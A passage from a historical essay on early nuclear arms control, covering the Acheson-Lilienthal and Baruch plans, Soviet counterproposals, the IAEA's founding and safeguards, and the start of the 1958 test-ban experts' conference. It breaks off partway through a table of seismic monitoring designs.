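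A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think that UN guards could stop a great power from doing this. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing its share. The final safeguard was that other countries could seize the plants within their own borders and start building bombs at about the same time. The report proposed no punishment beyond this, and Baruch later criticized the omission.

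### Safe and dangerous work, and denatured fuel

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues against giving the Authority a total monopoly, which would cause resentment, lose public support, and change American industrial practice for the worse. The consultants instead reserved only dangerous activities for the Authority. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after minor alterations. Those problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and making a weapon from that.

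| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for uranium and thorium, mining and refining them | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Making plutonium in reactors and separating it | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Governments and firms, under licence |
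| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Governments and firms, under licence and with frequent visits |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, since the fuel for safe power reactors had to come from the Authority's plants, which would also generate power. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of the world's nuclear power would belong to the Authority. They expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

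Denaturing made private nuclear power possible under this plan. It means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, such as uranium-235 with uranium-238, so that it still works in a reactor but is hard to use in a bomb. A thief would need an enrichment plant to separate the isotopes.

Some of the public thought denaturing solved the whole problem. General Groves called together a group of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to correct this impression, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. They wrote that a country would need between one and three years to build separation plants and recover enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but still possible. They still thought denaturing would be a useful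 part of a wider system.

The scientists were right to be cautious. Reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235 is denatured in this sense, but by Holdren's figures most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb uranium has already been done. Denaturing delays bomb-making only if nobody has a secret enrichment plant, so it depended on the Authority's monopoly and did not reduce the need for it.

### Giving up the American monopoly in stages

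The United States would have to hand over knowledge and plants, and the consultants wanted it to do so gradually. American delegates would first reveal enough theory for the UN Commission to understand the proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this disclosure might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would get the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last, when it took over research on explosives.

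The Authority would take control of physical things in a similar order. It would begin with raw materials, which meant a geological survey in every country that might have uranium, then move on to production plants and finally weapons. The consultants left it to the American government to decide when the United States should stop making bombs. They also reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed.

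The Acheson-Lilienthal Report separated the question of whether the finished system would work from the question of how fast the United States should give up its lead. It answered the first, which was technical, and left the second to the negotiators, who never settled it. The pace would not affect how well the system worked, but it could decide whether other governments accepted it.

### What Baruch changed

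President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan. Baruch's speech to the Commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), is best known for its statement that the delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, including the Authority's name. The Authority would still control dangerous plants, license safe work, and have the exclusive right to study explosives. Plants and stockpiles would still be spread around the world, and the transition would still happen in stages. He was vaguer about raw materials. The consultants had the Authority do all the mining, whereas Baruch wanted to bring uranium under its "dominion" in ways that would depend on the deposit. He warned the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing.

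Baruch added punishment to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for each in advance, as severe and as certain as possible, and said it might hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He argued that punishment had to be swift because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

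Any such penalty would have been subject to the Security Council veto, so Baruch insisted that the veto should not protect a country that broke the agreement. He limited this exception to atomic energy, but Goldschmidt (1986) points out in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Soviet government had made the veto a major condition of joining the United Nations only a year before. Bertrand Goldschmidt advised the French delegation to the Commission and later chaired the IAEA's board.

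The clause removing the veto over punishment did the plan great harm and achieved little. If inspectors caught the Soviet Union building bombs, the only penalty with any force would be war or the threat of it, and the other great powers could choose either without a Security Council vote. The report the Commission adopted in December even noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

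Baruch was also firmer than the consultants about the order of steps. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate control system was working and the penalties were in place. Congress was meanwhile passing the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing industrial know-how.

### Gromyko's convention

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986) prints the eight-article text. Governments would promise never to use, produce or store atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. A breach would be a grave crime against humanity, and each government would pass laws within six months to punish violators.

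The draft did not provide for inspection. Each state would police itself, and only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy. Goldschmidt puts the American stock at about half a dozen in mid-1946 and points out that Washington could not have hidden a significant part of a stock that small. So a treaty to abolish all atomic weapons would have been easier to verify in 1946 than at any time since.

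Gromyko proposed that a committee of the Commission study controls and sanctions, according to a secret cable, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The cable also records speeches in support of Baruch from Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico. Canada's delegate backed Baruch on the veto but suggested leaving such procedural matters until the members had agreed on the rest. Gromyko was blunter with reporters afterwards. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* quotes him as wanting the veto kept "in any circumstances".

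The American ambassador in Moscow reported that Soviet newspapers had printed most of Gromyko's speech and mentioned that other governments approved of Baruch's proposals, but had still not told their readers what those proposals were (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

At the end of July Gromyko made a small concession on enforcement. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, in addition to whatever their own governments did. But he thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace.

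### The vote of 30 December 1946

That autumn the Commission's experts agreed that control was technically feasible, while the Soviet delegation struggled to defend its position. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, uses cables from Stalin's personal archive to describe what happened in Moscow. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. He complained of "passive defense" and said the Soviet position was weak because the country seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification.

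Stalin told an American journalist later that month that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov cabled him from New York that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they ignored control, and suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. He asked only that the temporary inspectors for general arms reductions be separate from the permanent ones for atomic energy, because of this difference in how long they would serve.

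Molotov also conceded that no country should have a veto over the inspectors' daily work. By December the open disagreement was therefore narrower than in June. Both sides accepted an international inspectorate that could make its own decisions by majority vote, though they meant different things by it. They still disagreed about whether countries could veto punishment, who should own the plants, and whether the ban on weapons or the controls should come first.

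Baruch, with Truman's backing, decided to force the Soviet government to take a clear position. On 5 December he put his principles before the Commission as a resolution, and then pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Kihss (1946) describes the final session in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, written for the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko asked to go through the American proposals item by item. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much else the members agreed on, but dropped the idea. On 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

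The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so in practice the American plan had not won the triumph that Kihss described. Baruch resigned soon afterwards. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, his plan was a dead letter by early 1947. That February the Allies signed peace treaties that barred Italy, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland from having atomic weapons. Goldschmidt takes this as proof that nobody still expected a universal ban. It was also the first time the war's victors had written a nuclear rule for other countries but not for themselves.

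### The Soviet inspection plan and the deadlock

The Commission went on meeting, and Western diplomats and their scientific advisers spent much of 1947 working out the American plan in detail, although they knew it was useless without the Soviet Union. They spent many sessions on whether the new agency should own uranium still in the ground, and decided that it should belong to the state until it was mined. They also wanted the agency to set mining quotas for each country.

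On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a second Soviet plan which, unlike the first, included inspection. An International Control Commission with its own inspectors would visit mines and nuclear plants, check their accounts, and weigh and analyse their materials. It could investigate further if it suspected a violation. Each country would keep its own plants.

| Question | Plan of the Western majority | Soviet plan of June 1947 |
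|---|---|---|
| Who has the dangerous plants? | An international agency owns and manages them | National governments keep them |
| How does inspection work? | The agency runs the plants and can search anywhere for hidden ones | Inspectors visit periodically, with special investigations on suspicion |
| Who punishes violators? | The Security Council, without a veto | The Security Council, with the veto |
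| When does the United States give up its bombs? | After the system of control is working | Before the treaty on control is even concluded |

Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The majority discussed the plan at only a few meetings and voted it down nine to two in April 1948, after Goldschmidt and three other experts had drafted the reasons for rejecting it. They wrote that periodic visits would not prevent diversion, and that the plan offered no effective way to find secret plants or act quickly against a violator. They added that no country could realistically give up atomic weapons unless it was assured that every other country would be prevented from making them.

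Goldschmidt later found this embarrassing. By 1986, 127 states had joined the NPT and done what he and his colleagues had thought unrealistic. The inspections those states accepted resemble the Soviet plan of 1947 much more than Baruch's, though they leave out the uranium mines that the Soviet plan covered. He came to think that he and the other Western experts had been so taken with international ownership that they could not see the merits of anything less.

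In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse. According to the State Department's published papers, the Security Council voted nine to two on 22 June for an American resolution on the Commission's reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Council then merely passed the reports on to the General Assembly. Later that year the Soviet government dropped one of its main conditions by offering to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. By then the Berlin blockade had begun, and the West refused.

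Soviet scientists started their first reactor in Christmas week of 1946, a few days before the vote on Baruch's plan. They tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

In one common account, Baruch was to blame for the plan's failure. Summerscales writes that the consultants relied on trust and Baruch on enforcement, and that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the original report but rejected Baruch's version at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that neither Truman nor Baruch would compromise. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought that Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of through the UN.

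The Soviet objections went well beyond the veto clause, though the clause gave Gromyko an easy target, and most of them apply equally to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that international ownership and management of plants was "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Potyarkin and Kortunov, who give the official Soviet account, say that the agency would have put Soviet nuclear production under American control and let Americans collect military intelligence. They do not mention the veto as a reason. They even date the Baruch Plan to March 1946, the month of the consultants' report, as if the two were the same. Stalin would probably have rejected the plan even without Baruch's additions.

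The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle. The Authority's first job was to survey uranium deposits, so foreign geologists would have been travelling around the Soviet Union years before the United States gave up its last bomb. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviet government relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from an American atomic attack. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. The consultants had seen this as something to negotiate, but no American or Soviet proposal of 1946 or 1947 contained a schedule under which both sides took comparable risks at the same time.

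Holloway's evidence suggests that a fairer schedule would not have been enough to secure an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The cables of 1946 show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely and edited the wording of their proposals, but Holloway warns against concluding that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, which required a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan. The call for inspection in November 1946 fits this reading, since Skobeltsyn and Molotov both argued for it on the ground that the Soviet position looked weak.

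Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The recollection is late, and the cables deal with tactics at the UN rather than Stalin's aims, but nothing in them contradicts it, and the Soviet programme never slowed down for the talks. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin's resolve was therefore partly a judgement about the Americans, which may have been correct. *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, and that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient. The study also cautions that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

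Stalin's determination to get a bomb seems the best supported of these explanations, because it would have led him to reject any plan that kept the Soviet Union from having one. Baruch's terms mattered mostly because they made it easy for Stalin to refuse.

A more modest agreement may have had a better chance. Goldschmidt does not think the United States or the Soviet Union would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but he wonders whether serious talks on the Soviet inspection plan could have led to an early non-proliferation treaty. Two nuclear powers would have held small arsenals, and every other country would have been under inspection before the hydrogen bomb arrived. He admits that the diplomats could hardly have finished a convention before the Soviet test, and that the Politburo may have offered inspection only because it was sure the West would refuse.

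## The founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953–1957

Talks on international control had made no progress for five years when President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. Eisenhower proposed something much smaller, which became known as Atoms for Peace, instead of trying to revive the plan for an Authority that would run the world's dangerous nuclear plants.

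### A bank for uranium

Eisenhower asked the governments with nuclear programmes, including the Soviet Union's, to give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material, guard it against seizure and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and, above all, power stations in countries short of electricity.

David Fischer, who took part in the negotiations and later worked for the IAEA, explains in *Looking back* that the pool's main purpose was to reverse the arms race. Contributions would draw down American and Soviet stocks of fissile material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. In time both would also stop making it, and the agency would check that they had.

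Eisenhower thought governments could begin contributing material to the pool "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. This was his plan's great advantage over Baruch's. A government could hand over a few kilograms without disclosing how much it had left, so no foreigner had to visit a Soviet factory. But the pool would shrink the arsenals only if the American and Soviet governments gave material away faster than they produced it, and the plan did not require them to.

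The speech was also good propaganda. U.S. officials wrote in the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) that the speech helped counter a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. They conceded that Eisenhower had not explicitly mentioned safeguards but thought he had implied them.

### Molotov's objection

The two governments negotiated in 1954 mostly by exchanging notes. In January the Soviet government agreed to talk on condition that meetings about the agency alternate with meetings about a ban on using nuclear weapons. In March John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, sent an outline of the agency. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied on 27 April with two objections.

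The first objection was that the contributions would be too small to reduce anyone's arsenal and might lead the public to think the danger was passing. The second was that power reactors produce bomb material as a by-product, so an agency that spread reactors would add to the world's supply of it. Molotov wanted governments to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they discussed peaceful uses.

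Molotov was right that reactors could produce material for weapons. The Americans answered that there were ways to guard against its diversion, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. They answered his first objection by saying that Eisenhower's proposal was not meant to control atomic weapons. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's speech, in which he said that one of the agency's four aims was to begin reducing the destructive power of the atomic stockpiles.

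They added that they would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. On 22 September the Soviet government said it was ready to look at American ideas about safeguards, and the next day Dulles told the General Assembly that the United States would start work with other countries. In November the Soviet government stopped insisting that a ban on the use of nuclear weapons come first.

Experts from six countries met in Geneva in August 1955 to discuss how to stop nuclear material from being diverted from reactors. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American team, reported that the Soviet experts did not deny that inspection could work but showed no enthusiasm for it. The meeting may still have changed minds in Moscow. In July the Soviet government had wanted an agency that gave advice and arranged deals between states. On 1 October it accepted one that would hold fissile material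 and send out inspectors, as long as the inspectors respected the sovereign rights of the states they visited.

American experts were less confident about safeguards than the notes to Moscow suggested. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) describes a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission which estimated that, even with a 90 percent chance of detection, someone could divert enough material from a power reactor to build a bomb within five years. A Commission task force thought that the greatest possible assurance would require very intrusive inspection of all a country's facilities and records. Its members did not recommend giving up Atoms for Peace, because they expected that the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada would then become the leading exporter.

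### Eight governments, then twelve

In the summer of 1954 the United States first approached Britain and Canada. They brought in France, then Belgium and South Africa as the chief producers of uranium, and later Australia and Portugal, so that the group included every large producer outside the Soviet bloc. State Department officials saw that Latin America and nearly all of Asia and Africa were unrepresented. They considered inviting Brazil and India, but thought eight governments were already a lot for drafting a text.

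The Americans, British and Canadians wrote most of the draft. Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator, deliberately kept it general and left the details for the agency to settle later, so that arguments over them would not delay its founding. In August 1955 the eight sent their draft to all 84 states that belonged to the UN or its specialised agencies. They planned to collect comments, revise the text and then invite the other states to sign it.

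Many delegates in the General Assembly objected that autumn. Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's "sharp division between the 'haves' and the 'have-nots'". The eight gave way and promised a conference at which every prospective member could propose amendments. They also invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to help prepare the text for the conference.

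The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The American delegation arrived with a much more detailed set of safeguards, which the Atomic Energy Commission had helped to write and considered the minimum. James Wadsworth (1956) told Dulles in *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* that the twelve had adopted most articles unanimously. When they split, the vote was usually nine to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union in the minority. Wadsworth found the Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, surprisingly helpful. Zarubin suggested a final vote on the whole text so that the twelve could announce a unanimous result despite their reservations.

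### Who would sit on the Board

A Board of Governors would approve projects, run the safeguards and decide whether a state had broken the rules, so how to choose its members was the hardest question before the New York conference. The eight had considered giving states votes in proportion to their contributions, but their experts could not find a way to compare the value of different materials. They had also considered permanent seats, but other countries would catch up technically, a permanent member might contribute nothing, and all eight wanted a permanent seat.

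The 1955 draft statute provided for a board of 16 members. Five would be the most important contributors, five would come from the main uranium producers, and the agency's members would elect only the other six. In Washington, India and the Soviet Union asked for more weight on geography, while the five uranium producers at the talks defended their own position. The formal meeting stopped for four weeks so that delegates could bargain in private. India eventually suggested a formula that combined technical standing with geography. The Western states accepted it after adding two seats, which they expected to go to Western Europe and Latin America. India voted against the first of these seats and abstained on the whole formula.

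The U.S. State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) sets out the result:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The states most advanced in atomic technology, including uranium production | The outgoing Board |
| 5 | The most advanced state in each region that the first five do not cover | The outgoing Board |
| 2 | Two of four other uranium producers: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal | The outgoing Board |
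| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | The outgoing Board |
| 10 | States from all regions except North America, which need not have one | The General Conference of all members |

Wadsworth assured Dulles that at least 13 of the 23 members would side with the United States on important questions, though his list of them adds up to 14.

When 82 states met in New York on 20 September 1956, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed more Board seats for Africa and the Middle East, but the proposal failed on a tied vote of 26 to 26. Denmark and Iran wanted the Board to consider what a state actually contributed when choosing members, because under the new formula a technically advanced state could keep its seat without giving the Agency anything. They withdrew the amendment. All twelve drafting governments, including India and the Soviet Union, defended the text, arguing that changing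 one part would unravel the rest.

Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, report in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the critics won two concessions. Members would consider a general review of the Statute after five years, and all six elected places on the commission that prepared the Agency's opening went to Asian, African and Latin American states.

### India's objections to safeguards

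A state accepted safeguards, including inspection, when it signed an agreement for a particular project, not when it joined the Agency. The safeguards covered the materials and equipment in that project. The leading nuclear states were unlikely to ask the Agency for help, so its inspectors would work in the countries that did.

This suited the suppliers. Ozga reports that the American government did not intend to accept any meaningful inspection of its civil programme, and that Britain's civil programme was fully integrated with its military one. American, British and Canadian officials considered making recipients promise not to build weapons at all, but dropped the idea because they expected other governments, particularly the French, to accuse them of a double standard.

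India made that accusation anyway. Its delegation, led by the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that the Agency would gain lasting power over the economies of poor countries while the suppliers escaped control. The Indians also suggested that a state with a military programme should get no help from the Agency, because fuel for its civil reactors would free its own material for bombs. They asked for three changes to the safeguards:

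- each project agreement, rather than the Statute, would settle which safeguards applied;
- states would not have to account for uranium ore and other source material;
- states could keep the plutonium that their reactors made and store it for later peaceful use, with the Agency keeping track of it.

Zarubin supported the general complaint. He said safeguards would mean something only if they also covered suppliers and came with a ban on nuclear weapons. He thought that until then it was enough for recipients to promise not to make weapons and to send written reports.

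India was right that the system was unequal, and Wadsworth's arithmetic suggests that India had reason to distrust the Board. But under Zarubin's alternative, nobody could have checked whether the promises and reports were true. The Americans worried most about plutonium. It had little use in reactors in 1956, so many countries would build up stocks that could be made into bomb parts in weeks or less. Bhabha's delegation replied that the Board might withhold material a country needed for its development, for political reasons unrelated to safety.

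Delegates spent about half of the conference's debates on safeguards. Under the settlement, states still had to account for the source material in Agency projects. They could keep, under continuing safeguards, as much plutonium as they could use for research or in reactors existing or under construction. They had to deposit the rest with the Agency, which had to return it promptly when they had a use for it. Bechhoefer and Stein thought this weakened the Agency's control little at first, since hardly any plutonium would qualify for the exception. The exception would grow as countries built reactors that could use plutonium.

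Other amendments limited the inspectors further. Switzerland secured a rule that the Agency could reject a reactor design only if it would serve a military purpose, was unsafe or made safeguards impossible to apply. The Swiss also proposed a ban on disclosing industrial secrets, which the conference adopted by 76 votes to none. Poland, with Soviet and Indian support, tried and failed to make states' obligations subject to their sovereign rights. Thailand secured a clause that expanded the scope for inspection by letting any state volunteer its own nuclear activities.

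The conference approved the Statute unanimously, and 70 states signed it on 26 October 1956. In the United States, a small group campaigned to stop the Senate from ratifying it. Bechhoefer's *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) suggests that the campaign may be why the government never published Wadsworth's conference report, which gave other countries much of the credit and might have helped the campaigners. The Senate ratified the Statute, and it entered into force in July 1957.

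### What the Statute allows

The Statute directs the Agency to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure "so far as it is able" that its help does not serve a military purpose. Members may offer the Agency fissile material, equipment and services. A state that wants to build a reactor can ask for these, and the Board judges whether the project is useful, safe and properly funded. The Agency can also help the state find a lender, but it takes no financial responsibility for the project.

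Article XII, on safeguards, lets the Agency examine reactor designs, demand operating records and reports, and control how a state reprocesses its used fuel. After consulting the state, the Agency can also send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves it. Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers unprecedented and were struck by how little the delegates argued about them. The long arguments came later, when governments had to write the detailed rules.

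If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop the Agency's help, ask for materials back and suspend the state's membership. But it has no means of collecting the materials if the state refuses, and any action by the Security Council is subject to the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

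| Question | Authority proposed in 1946 | IAEA under its Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the dangerous plants? | The Authority | States and their companies, though the Agency may build facilities of its own |
| Whom does it control? | Every country | States that ask for help or volunteer |
| What happens to existing bombs? | The United States gives them up in stages | Nothing |
| Who looks for secret plants? | The Authority, everywhere | Nobody |
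| What happens to a violator? | Under Baruch's version, fixed penalties without a veto | Loss of help, and a report to the Security Council |

A few ideas from 1946 survived in weaker form. The Agency must spread its stores of fissile material around the world, as the Authority would have done, and a state may not stockpile plutonium from Agency projects. But the purpose had narrowed from stopping states from getting the bomb to stopping them from using the Agency's help to get it. A state could build a bomb with its own uranium and its own reactor without breaking the Statute. American analysts knew that giving up international operation of nuclear plants would weaken control. Two weeks after Eisenhower's speech, one at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that without it there could be no assurance against the loss of small quantities of material.

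### Why the pool stayed small

The Statute allowed the Agency to act as Eisenhower's bank, but obliged nobody to put anything in it. Wadsworth told Dulles that a state which joined was committed only to paying its small share of the administrative budget. The three governments that had bombs made these pledges:

| Country | Uranium-235 or other fissile material pledged |
|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg, plus an amount equal to all other members' contributions up to July 1960 |
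| Soviet Union | 50 kg |
| Britain | 20 kg |

The IAEA later defined a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as 25 kilograms. By that measure, even if all the pledged uranium was highly enriched, the Soviet pledge would have been enough for two bombs and the British pledge for less than one. The American pledge was much larger, but it came out of 20,000 kilograms that the government had already set aside that February for peaceful use by friendly countries.

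In *History of the IAEA*, Fischer calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not work until the American and Soviet governments had decided to disarm. Fissile material was still scarce in the Soviet Union, and no inducement would have persuaded its leaders to give up much of it. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. Within a decade, highly enriched uranium was so plentiful that supply hardly limited the arms race, so a modest pool would have made no difference even if the governments had filled it.

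There was also little demand for the fuel. Nuclear power did not become a practical source of electricity until the 1960s, although Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that it was "here-now-today".

### Bilateral deals

States that did want nuclear fuel could get it more easily directly from the United States. It began pursuing bilateral agreements in autumn 1954, when the talks with Moscow were going badly, and by October 1956 it had negotiated 41 of them with 39 countries. Most covered small research reactors, and seven covered power reactors.

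The Agency could not match the terms of American agreements. Unless the Board decided otherwise, members initially offered it material for only a year at a time, while American agreements generally guaranteed fuel for at least five years. The United States also lowered its net price by paying customers for the plutonium in their used fuel, but the Agency had no profitable use for plutonium. The Agency would also have to recover much of the cost of its inspections from the states it inspected. Bechhoefer and Stein warned in 1957 that nearly all feasible projects might go ahead without the Agency.

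The American government did not intend to undermine the Agency. Its bilateral agreements gave American inspectors much the same rights as Article XII, and from mid-1956 they included a promise to discuss handing the inspections over to the Agency. But the government refused to make the Agency the only channel for nuclear exports, and according to Ozga it gave its bilateral agreements priority over creating the Agency.

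Suppliers then began to compete by relaxing their conditions. Britain sold Italy and Japan natural-uranium reactors without safeguards on the uranium. A task force of the US Atomic Energy Commission found in December 1955 that officials trying to win customers from the British and the Soviets had given little or no thought to diversion from power reactors. The United States at first limited the fuel it exported for research reactors to less than 20 percent uranium-235. It dropped the general limit in 1958, partly because Britain had none, and began to allow fuel with up to 90 percent uranium-235 for certain reactors.

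The Soviet Union sent no inspectors to its customers but controlled them more tightly in other ways. It supplied mostly small reactors and only low-enriched fuel, and it sent technicians, some of whom knew how to spot signs of diversion. It also required customers to return their used fuel, and those that did had no plutonium to extract. These terms were closer than the American agreements to the 1946 idea of keeping dangerous work out of national hands, though that work stayed with one government instead of an international body.

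### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Critics have said since the 1960s that Eisenhower's programme helped other countries towards nuclear weapons. The British writer Leonard Beaton said in 1966 that "only a social psychologist could hope to explain" why states with the bomb had tried to make the world safer by spreading the industry needed to make it. The argument builds on Molotov's. The programme also trained people who could handle plutonium, and safeguards under the Statute covered only what the Agency or a cooperating supplier had provided. The exports included bomb-usable material, such as the fuel enriched to 90 percent that Fischer notes the United States supplied for a research reactor in South Africa. South Africa later built nuclear weapons with uranium it enriched itself.

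Fischer replies that nuclear technology was going to spread whatever the United States did. American secrecy under the 1946 Act had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building the bomb. In his view, the United States could either keep trying to repair a failing policy of secrecy or take the lead in attaching controls to exports, which no other country showed any interest in doing. He also thinks that a country's technical means mattered less in the end than whether its government believed it needed the bomb.

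This is good reason to doubt that continued secrecy would have kept the number of nuclear states at three, but it does not settle whether the United States had to export so early and on such easy terms. Officials justified the exports by pointing to foreign competitors, but by Ozga's account Britain and Canada followed the American lead into bilateral deals, and the Soviet Union joined in to avoid losing a propaganda contest. The United States had therefore helped create the competition it later cited as its reason for relaxing controls. Waiting a few years would probably not have kept reactors from countries determined to have them, but it might have let the suppliers agree on common safeguards before they had customers to lose.

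## The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

The IAEA's founders left existing arsenals alone, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing new bombs. In 1954 an American test with the force of 15 million tons of TNT dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Protests against testing grew. A ban also appealed to diplomats, who wanted a small first step after a decade of failed arms control talks. It would make developing a bomb harder for other countries.

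As in 1946, the American government wanted working controls before it promised anything, and the Soviet government wanted the promise first. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out the controls before the diplomats met, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he agreed in May. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that Moscow took Eisenhower's phrase to mean that the studies were a formality on the way to a ban, while Washington wanted them to show whether a ban was possible at all.

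### The Conference of Experts

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The West sent one delegation, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. The CIA's Herbert Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the delegations from the last three only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written.

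The physicist James Fisk led the Western side. The other American delegates were Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban, and Robert Bacher, who cautiously favoured one. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent three junior observers. Secretary of State Dulles had told reporters that he did not expect "any need for political guidance".

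The experts compared four ways of detecting an explosion from a distance. Instruments could pick up its pressure wave in the air or the sea. In the sea, the wave from even a small explosion carries 10,000 kilometres. Receivers could catch its radio pulse, though beyond 1,000 kilometres the pulse was hard to tell from lightning. Ground stations and aircraft could collect radioactive debris, the only conclusive proof that an explosion was nuclear. Seismographs could record the shaking of the ground. For tests in the air or the ocean, results from one method could be checked against another. But a deep underground explosion sends no pressure wave into the air and releases no debris, so only seismographs could detect it.

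Earthquakes and underground explosions both shake the ground, but the first movement should differ. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it move down first at some stations. The experts wanted clear records from at least five stations to identify an earthquake this way. They had only one contained underground explosion to check the method against, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

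The number of stations, or control posts, depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the standard history of the talks, describe three designs:

| Design | Control posts | Performance underground, by Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons |
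| American | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
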